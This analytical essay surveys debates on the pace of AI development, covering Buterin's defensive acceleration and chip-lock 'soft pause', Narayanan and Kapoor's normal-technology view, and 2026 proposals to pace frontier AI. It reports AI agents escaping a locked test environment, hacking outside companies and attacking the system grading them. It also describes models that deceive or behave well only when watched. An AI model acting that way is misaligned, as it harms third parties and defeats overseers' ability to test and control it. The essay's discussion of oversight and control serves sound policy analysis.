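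Klein and Thompson want to fix this by making the state better at getting things done. One of their models is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. In 2020 the government helped pay for factories and promised to buy doses, so companies could start manufacturing before trials showed whether the vaccines worked. Regulators authorised the first vaccine that December.

*Abundance* opens with an imagined 2050 in which AI has shortened the working week and the public shares its profits. A reader could accept Andreessen's view of growth and delay and still want more public investment. But the case for building homes and railways faster doesn't automatically apply to AI, because people worry that AI could escape human control.

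### Choosing a direction

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. He points out that life expectancy has risen so much over the past century that even the world wars look like brief dips on the chart, and he thinks drug regulators cost lives by being too cautious. But he does not believe that the pursuit of profit alone will lead to the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because countries signed a treaty to protect it. Solar panels improved so much because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research.

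Buterin also thinks that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10 per cent on average. He fears that people would end up as pets even under a friendly superintelligence, like the benevolent machines in Iain Banks's Culture novels, which look after human beings but make all the important decisions. He would rather develop AI as tools that people direct, then link it more closely to human brains, and perhaps eventually merge the two.

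Buterin calls the broader approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. It builds on an older idea from effective altruism, that people should develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He adds a concern with power. He judges a technology first by whether it helps people defend themselves more than it helps others attack them, and second by whether it spreads power or concentrates it.

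He connects the two through political history. Switzerland's mountains made the country hard to invade, which helped it survive with much of its power held by local cantons. On the open Eurasian steppe, attack was easy and conquerors thrived. Where attack is easy, he argues, people either live with constant danger or accept a protector who may never give up power. But good defence does not guarantee freedom, since a medieval castle protected the people who sheltered inside and also gave its lord power over them.

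Buterin applies these tests in four areas. Physical defence includes supplies and communications that keep working in a war. Biological defence protects people from disease. Cyber defence deals with attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as the theft of cryptocurrency. Information defence covers less clear-cut cases, such as misinformation. There he likes Community Notes, Twitter's fact-checking system, which favours notes approved by users across the political spectrum. More recently, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", which is meant to keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

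### Sorting technologies for a pandemic

Indoor air filters, a defense against pandemics, pass both tests. They remove viruses and are of almost no use to an attacker, and any school or café can install one without giving anybody power over its visitors.

Buterin mentions a scenario in which everyone must wear a tracking tag that constantly uploads sound and video for machines to interpret. The tag might catch someone making a deadly virus, but it would also let whoever ran the system watch and listen to people in their homes.

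According to *My techno-optimism*, a person in 2023 could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the DNA within five days. Mail-order DNA spreads power widely, but some of the people who gain that power may want to start a pandemic.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out even though only 60 per cent of people follow basic precautions, wearing a mask when an air tester detects the virus and staying at home if they test positive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters halve that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people take precautions that prevent two-thirds of the infections they would otherwise cause, the average falls by another 40 per cent, to 0.9. A round of 1,000 cases then leads to about 350 cases ten rounds later, without anyone having to force the other 40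 per cent to cooperate. Filters alone would lead to about 58,000 cases, and with precautions alone each person would still infect 1.8 others, so the disease would keep spreading.

Most technologies are harder to classify as defensive or offensive than air filters. Gitcoin, which funds open-source projects, treats vaccination and water purification as purely defensive, but says that encryption and AI require a judgement about the overall balance between defence and offence. Encryption, for example, protects both dissidents and extortionists. Even vaccine research is not clear-cut, because scientists who learn how a virus spreads may also learn how to make it spread faster.

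Buterin admits that classifications will be imperfect. He counts nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral, for example, but the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. He answers that "freedom" has unclear cases too, and people do not give up on freedom because of them. This is a reasonable defence of d/acc as a guide for a charity, which can fund the clear cases and leave the others alone. It is less helpful with AI, because a model that finds a flaw in a program may help the program's owner fix it or a thief exploit it.

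Another problem is that his examples of past success, against smog and damage to the ozone layer, involved harms that built up over decades, so people had time to notice and respond. A superintelligence that escaped control might not leave time for a second attempt.

### Paying for defence

Someone also has to pay for defensive technology. A café's air filter protects passers-by and customers' families, who pay nothing for it, so the market will provide too few filters. Buterin wants much of this technology to be open source, which makes it even harder to charge for.

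One of Buterin's answers is quadratic funding. A sponsor tops up donations so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of what people gave. A project receives $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. The method rewards projects that many people value, but Buterin acknowledges the criticism that it turns into a popularity contest. He also points out that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war.

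In his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors have the easier task of judging which of two projects contributed more to a particular result. AI models then estimate the answers to all the other comparisons, and the system relies most on the models that best match the jurors' judgements.

Some defensive products can also attract ordinary investors. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised a programme for people who want to found defensive companies. The programme covers their living costs for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

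### Liability and the soft pause

Critics in AI safety told Buterin that defence would take too long. They argued that if AGI was three years away and superintelligence another three, society also had to slow down the dangerous technology. He found this the most compelling objection to his first essay and answered it in January 2025.

Buterin was wary of regulation that fits only current technology. California's 2024 bill SB-1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, by his figure. Buterin also expected governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

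He therefore preferred to start with liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what to do with an AI model and would then have a reason to choose one that reliably follows instructions. Since some users are poor or anonymous, he would also extend liability to the companies that build AI or offer it as a service.

His most unusual idea is to extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. For example, people could sue a power company if an AI took over its badly protected computers. This would give such companies a strong reason to improve their security. But it could also punish the victims of attacks they could not have stopped, and a lawsuit would do little good after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the defendant or kill the claimants.

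If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. This "soft pause" would give humanity more time at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a lock that needed three digital signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any signature was missing, the chips would stop. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so a government could not quietly exempt its army. Consumer computers would keep working.

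The scheme treats countries equally, but if three separate bodies hold the signatures, each could veto industrial AI everywhere. That is a lot of central power, which advocates of defensive acceleration distrust. The pause would also hinder researchers who need large computers to design vaccines or repair software, even though it is meant to give them more time for that work.

Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps. He expects that whatever requires a supercomputer one year will probably run on a laptop five years later, so society would need better defences by then.

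### The debate with Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated acceleration publicly in March 2026. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) runs for more than an hour and a half and covers open source, autonomous AI and whether anyone can steer technological progress. a16z crypto is part of Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, which re-released the debate as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The firm lists the re-release beside "The Case Against an AI Pause", an episode featuring Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's technology chief and one of the debate's two moderators.

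Verdon and Buterin both want to stop a few companies or governments from monopolising AI. Both favour open-source AI as a safeguard, but they disagree about what else would help. According to MEXC's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, Verdon argued that broad acceleration is the best way to prevent monopoly, while Buterin wanted defensive, decentralised infrastructure.

Verdon's remedy works only if the companies that are behind improve faster than the leader. If one company's AI is twice as good as another's and both double in quality, the leader's is still twice as good. Buterin fears that the leader would pull further ahead once AI began to improve itself. He has also seen how much work it takes to keep power spread out in Ethereum, his cryptocurrency network. The share held by the most popular program for running the network fell from over 70 per cent to below 45 per cent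 by 2023, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it.

They also disagree about whether to slow AI down. Coinlive reports that Buterin does not oppose AGI but thinks it would be safer in eight years than in four. He considers a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. He argues that computing power alone cannot speed up progress that takes account of people's circumstances, and describes American cities where some residents build advanced technology while others are homeless.

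He has become more specific since 2023, when he wrote that even a ten-year delay to technology in general would be extremely harmful. That year he also ran nine small social media polls about AI. In each one, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everybody to a monopoly held by a single company, government or international body. The polls were informal and not representative, but they help explain why he looks for ways to slow AI that do not put one organisation in charge.

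In the debate he doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path. Verdon, who expects governments to cheat on any pause, thinks it cannot. Buterin's chip locks would make cheating harder because they would not rely on governments to keep their promises, but governments would first have to agree to install them.

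## The forecast that AI's effects will be gradual

Narayanan and Kapoor, who set out the normal technology view in an April 2025 essay, expect AI to change the world gradually. They accept that models will probably keep improving indefinitely, but they expect people to take decades to turn better models into useful products and reorganise their work around them. Buterin and Verdon, by contrast, both expect more capable models to change the world soon after they are built, which is why the two argue over the pace of AI.

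### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish adoption, one person's or company's decision to use a technology, from its diffusion through society. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, divides the path from invention to adaptation into four stages and illustrates them with programming. The large language model is the invention, and a code editor that runs on it is the innovation. In early adoption, individuals use such tools to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, software could become extremely personalised.

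Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Invention slows when researchers concentrate on fashionable ideas. For decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, and a lack of suitable chips also slowed their development. The forecast depends least on these limits to invention.

Innovation is slow because a product has to work outside the laboratory. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. A prescription was an excellent clue in past records because it meant the doctor had already spotted the problem, but for the same reason it was useless for an early warning.

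The danger of mistakes slowed the development of self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and within a few hours played better than any human. Car companies use a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and that driving yields data for improving the software. But a car that learns on real streets can kill someone, so the companies could expand each round only cautiously, and the process took over twenty years.

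The third limit is how fast people change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The fourth is how fast organisations and laws change. Factory owners who switched to electricity had to rearrange their buildings, give workers more autonomy, and hire and train people differently. Some institutions hardly change. American air traffic controllers still rely on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

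### Exams and real work

If this is right, test scores are a poor guide to AI's effects. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Lawyers also have to prepare filings, where there is no single right answer and good lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same problem arises in other professions, because the tasks that are easiest to mark, and so to turn into a benchmark, are seldom the ones that define a profession.

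Narayanan and Kapoor find the same weakness in forecasts. Users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the site defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would rather build a product and see how much it helps professionals in realistic conditions.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) describes his team's comparison of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether a model gives the same result each time, handles small changes, detects its own failures, and fails in ways people can repair.

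Two AI agents can have the same accuracy score but differ in how consistent they are. Suppose one always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks. A company can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. Another fails at random in 30 per cent of its attempts, whatever the task, so it has only about a 3 per cent chance of completing ten tasks in a row without a mistake.

This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerated how soon companies could hand over whole jobs to AI. But developers are trying to close this gap, and one that knew exactly which qualities its customers found missing could start training its models for them.

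### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor say that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people owe most of theirs to knowledge and tools. Our bodies and brains differ little from those of our distant ancestors, who would still have found us superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scale that many people who fear superintelligence picture, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and AI soon far above us. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan's point that an AI's power depends partly on its surroundings, which are "something that we control".

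People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can keep a very capable AI from becoming powerful, so they concentrate their safety efforts on alignment, which means getting the AI to act as people intend. Because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, they concentrate instead on keeping capable systems from gaining power. A bank, for instance, can refuse to let an AI move money, however well the AI understands finance.

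A sufficiently capable AI might get around the refusal by talking an employee into helping. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits how well anyone can do. They think few important tasks are like chess, where a machine's speed gives it an overwhelming advantage.

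The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, disputed this. He argued that evolution shaped people for life on the African savannah, and that there is no reason to think it produced the best possible forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that he had missed their point, because they do not think biology fixes how well people forecast. They argued that people can learn and can use AI, so better AI improves human forecasts as well as AI forecasts.

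That reply works only while people still contribute something. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice. Much of their confidence that people will keep control depends on how many other tasks become like chess in this respect, which is a factual question.

### Work as supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does so. Something similar happened in industry. Most people once worked with their hands, but many factory workers now program robots, monitor assembly lines and deal with breakdowns. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

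They prefer oversight methods that engineers already use. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, and automatic circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Under the principle of "least privilege", an AI gets access only to what it needs for its task. They do not think a person should approve every decision, because that would waste most of the benefit and the person would soon approve things without looking.

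Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do most of the work of controlling AI voluntarily, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they expect regulators to do the rest. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader. The more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and closed, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, sold its self-driving unit. But four or five companies are a small sample, and a car crash is easy to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that markets worked much less well for social media, whose harms are hard to trace to a particular company.

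"AI as Normal Technology" warns that a company that has people check every decision will lose out to less careful competitors. The same pressure could lead companies to cut back on the audits and monitoring the paper recommends instead, especially if AI failures are rare but occasionally severe.

### Resilience

A policy that protects people from an uncontrollable superintelligence may make ordinary AI more dangerous, and a policy that makes ordinary AI safer may increase the risk from superintelligence. For example, controlling a superintelligence might require governments to let only a few organizations control AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to exploit, deceive or spy on others, which concentrated power makes worse. They therefore doubt that policymakers can simply compromise between the two approaches.

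They recommend resilience instead. This includes steps that would help under any forecast, such as protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government and requiring companies to report serious incidents. They also favour more competition, open models and a variety of regulators, but because of the risk from a superintelligence, they want governments to pursue these three measures cautiously and be ready to reverse course.

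Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. For example, researchers know little about how criminals use AI, and governments could pay for studies or require companies to disclose what they see. Jotwell's reviewer reads their essay as implying that new safety laws would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. That reading fits laws premised on superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor do support transparency rules and safety regulation for particular industries.

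Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model because an AI asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can catch the fraud whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor think these defences would also help against an AI that acted against its developers' wishes.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the danger is real, but the uncertainty could be resolved by research. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. They want the research on misalignment done before governments take drastic action. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, and the comparison is reassuring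 only if the research on misalignment also produces an answer in time.

Gradualists expect useful AI to spread too slowly, so they want governments to help it along. For example, the United States gave electronic signatures legal force in 2000, which made people more willing to do business online. Gradualists also want stronger social safety nets, and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

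### Can AI speed up its own spread?

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, AI can write the software that connects it to a company's systems and help train the staff. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) goes further and sees no reason why AI could not learn to do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. Companies could pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. That would get around one barrier that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on, the unwritten know-how in every organisation.

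Narayanan's best reply uses the example of software engineering, where AI has spread especially fast. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that the engineers understand and can take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. If AI made that third ten times faster, a 100-hour project would still take about 70 hours, and if AI wrote the code instantly, it would take 67. He adds that the other two parts may grow as code gets easier to produce.

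The arithmetic holds only as long as AI does not affect the other two-thirds of the work, and theahura expects that it will. But some of that work does not depend on ability. A hospital needs someone legally responsible for a treatment, however good its software is. New companies can organise around AI from the start and avoid the slow rebuilding that delayed electrification, but those in medicine face the same regulators as existing companies. AI could therefore spread quickly in lightly regulated business and slowly in medicine, which would make a single forecast for the whole economy misleading.

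Software also reaches users much faster than machinery does. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool is different from using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day.

The release of GPT-5 in 2025 partly undercuts the example. OpenAI's new model chose automatically when to think, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a sign that companies now have to improve their products as well as their models. It also means that a single change to a product can remove a barrier to adoption almost immediately.

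They have changed their minds about one part of this objection. At first they attributed the sense that AI was arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but by September 2025 they thought it had a real cause. In the 1990s people could put off deciding whether to use the internet until computers became cheaper, and meanwhile they got some practice at work or at a friend's house. Now everyone gets a new AI capability at once and has to decide immediately whether to use it. They still think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

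### Danger before release

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of safety relies on people coming to trust AI systems gradually. On their view, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. But an AI company may use its newest model for its own research long before selling it. During that time the company's staff can test the model, but hospitals, insurers and customers have no chance to object.

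Tests also fail if a model behaves well only while it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem". They point out that researchers can examine a model's inner workings and use other AIs to look for deception. These advantages do not guarantee success, and the argument from gradual trust is weakest where a system has learned to pass the tests.

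The greatest fear is of an AI that improves itself. Derek Thompson writes that cars changed the world, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." Narayanan answers that the main obstacles to rapid change are outside the computer. A company might use AI to design a promising cancer drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

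This argument is persuasive about cures but much less reassuring about weapons, since someone can release a virus without a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments should control access to dangerous materials and equipment, as they already do. Their essay also leaves out military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it means the essay's conclusions about safety don't cover military AI.

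### What "normal" rules out

Several critics accept much of the forecast but reject the name "normal technology". Narayanan expects AI to take over a growing share of the tasks that people now do, and *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that automation on this scale would be highly abnormal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but says the more important question is whether AI could change what it means to be human. It also argues that they wrongly assume a technology that arrives gradually must resemble earlier ones.

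That last criticism is strong. AI may spread as slowly as electricity did, but people also have to check whether an AI system is deceiving them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they did not use "normal" to mean dull or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. They think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

They describe this as a very weak claim, which seems "almost tautological" to people who already agree, but weaker claims are harder to test. They say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the theory, because it concerns what happens after invention. This position is consistent and leaves adoption as the main evidence. But their view is also a prescription, so they allow that human choices could still bring about something like *AI 2027*. If AI did transform society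 in five years, a defender could say that institutions had failed to follow the advice.

Other parts of the view are easier to test. One is the prediction that AI will not clearly beat teams of trained forecasters who have their usual tools. There is also some evidence for separating technology from its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, described what he expected AI to be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he got the social effects mostly wrong. He conceded the point about social effects in a discussion with one of them. One person's forecasts prove little, but these fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory.

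### What could change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold the theory, but they have become more explicit about when it might fail. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then repeats the process. They wrote in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan took seriously the companies that say they are racing towards it, and described it as achievable in the laboratory. He said the normal technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might cause.

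He still does not expect AI self-improvement to lead straight to superintelligence, because the term covers very different things. At one extreme, an AI tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps those that work. He dismisses this as "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning automatic adjustment of a model's settings. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects early self-improvement to help most with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed. His team is testing the harder, creative part by giving AI agents research problems that human experts have solved in work not yet published.

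In the same keynote, Narayanan agreed with people who claim that AGI, in one sense of the term, is already here. He thinks today's models could transform the economy even if they never improved, as people gradually fix the problems of reliability, regulation and missing know-how. He expects that to take a couple of decades. It follows that a country gains little by reaching a technical milestone first.

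He also said that alignment would not be enough, because if AIs owned companies and hired and fired people, the damage to human dignity and democracy would already be catastrophic, even if the AIs did what their makers intended. He thinks people can stay in charge, but only if they win political fights over where to allow AI to act alone.

The alarm over AI safety in the autumn does not seem to have changed Narayanan's view. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) describes how safety fears dominated public debate in September after a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. In October, Narayanan was the guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), which presented him as the advocate of treating AI much like earlier revolutionary technologies. Jeffrey Ding, whose research on diffusion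 helped shape the theory, has moved further towards it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* quotes him as saying that since 2017 people around him have always thought AGI was two years away. The repeated failure of such predictions is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it doesn't show that the next warning is false.

Narayanan and Kapoor are turning one of their projects, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system for AI abilities that could transform particular industries. If AI gained those abilities, their claims about slow institutions would face a much harder test but would not be refuted. In 2025 they had not seen AI spread rapidly through any work where mistakes have serious consequences, even where no regulation prevented it. If hospitals, courts or banks began handing high-stakes decisions to AI within a few years, that would seriously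 weaken the comparison with electricity.

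## The case for deliberately pacing AI development

Supporters of pacing worry most about AI that helps build better AI, the development that Narayanan and Kapoor say would most threaten their own theory. If each model speeds up work on the next, developers have less and less time to understand each one before a stronger one arrives. During 2026, many people who build frontier models came to share this worry.

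### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

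Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI in case that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted this response in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argued that the preparation could not wait, because without it companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

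Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the events that led up to the letter. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. A week before the letter, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face.

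### Amodei's speed limit

By September, Amodei thought preparing to slow down was no longer enough, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

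The forecast is his own guess. But these agents attacked real companies during a test, which is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that danger will come mainly from deployment.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

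In November he turned the idea into an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out its five parts. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started to train a frontier model, started to use one internally or released one. Government or licensed private testers could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks. A company could not pass certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

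The remaining part, the speed limit, would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

If AI became so good at research that a model could produce its successor almost instantly, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. At today's pace the rule would slow development much less, because older models could keep helping with research while the new one waited. The rule would therefore have the most effect when the danger is greatest. Its weak point is the phrase "significantly more capable", because a company might advance through many small improvements without triggering the wait.

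Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 generations a year in the same example. Its safety and security staff can use a new model from the start. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, though that count is little evidence of whether the next model will behave well. Amodei calls these steps experiments, and Anthropic could abandon them.

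### OpenAI's moving limits

On the day Amodei published his outline, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

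Amodei's proposals deal mostly with AI that misbehaves or that people misuse. Altman and Brockman also worry about AI that does exactly what its makers intended. Even then, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A government might keep the right to approve every plan its AI proposed but be unable to tell good plans from bad ones. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up control in this way.

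The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes read OpenAI's post as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, since a limit that rises only after a company proves its safeguards would still hold back a company that could not prove them. But someone has to judge the proof, and the Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier or government overseer. They did report that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which materially weakened its competitive position.

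### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, often a word or part of one, from an enormous collection of writing. Pachocki argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

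Suppose a model predicting a line of computer code gives the fragment that actually comes next a probability of 1/2, and the fragment after that a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, the same as if the model had given each fragment a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is therefore 4, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

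Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a perplexity of about 2. It tests its models on internal code that it excludes from their training, so they cannot do well by remembering the answers.

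Perplexity has the advantage of reflecting better methods as well as bigger computers. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus prefers it to a limit on computing power because much of the recent acceleration has come from using the same computing power more efficiently. This also weakens the case for Buterin's soft pause, which would work by switching off chips.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss would have drawbacks, such as leaving out much of what makes models capable.

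A limit on perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a company rewards a model for outputs that score well. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds that OpenAI's loss also hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the company's progress in that time therefore came from other parts of training, and a limit on perplexity would have missed it.

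Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model that learns from scores may learn to get a high score without doing the task, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do when they attacked their grader.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts they would, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it did not cover.

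Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Models also divide text differently. If one model treats a word as a single fragment and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it gives the whole word the same probability. Companies could fix both problems by measuring loss per character on a shared text, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

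Mowshowitz thinks these faults matter less at first, because a company's scores can still show how fast its own models are improving. That is a good reason to publish the scores, but setting a limit also requires knowing at what score models become dangerous. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, a company that stopped at 0.70 would not know whether its models were well short of dangerous or already past that point.

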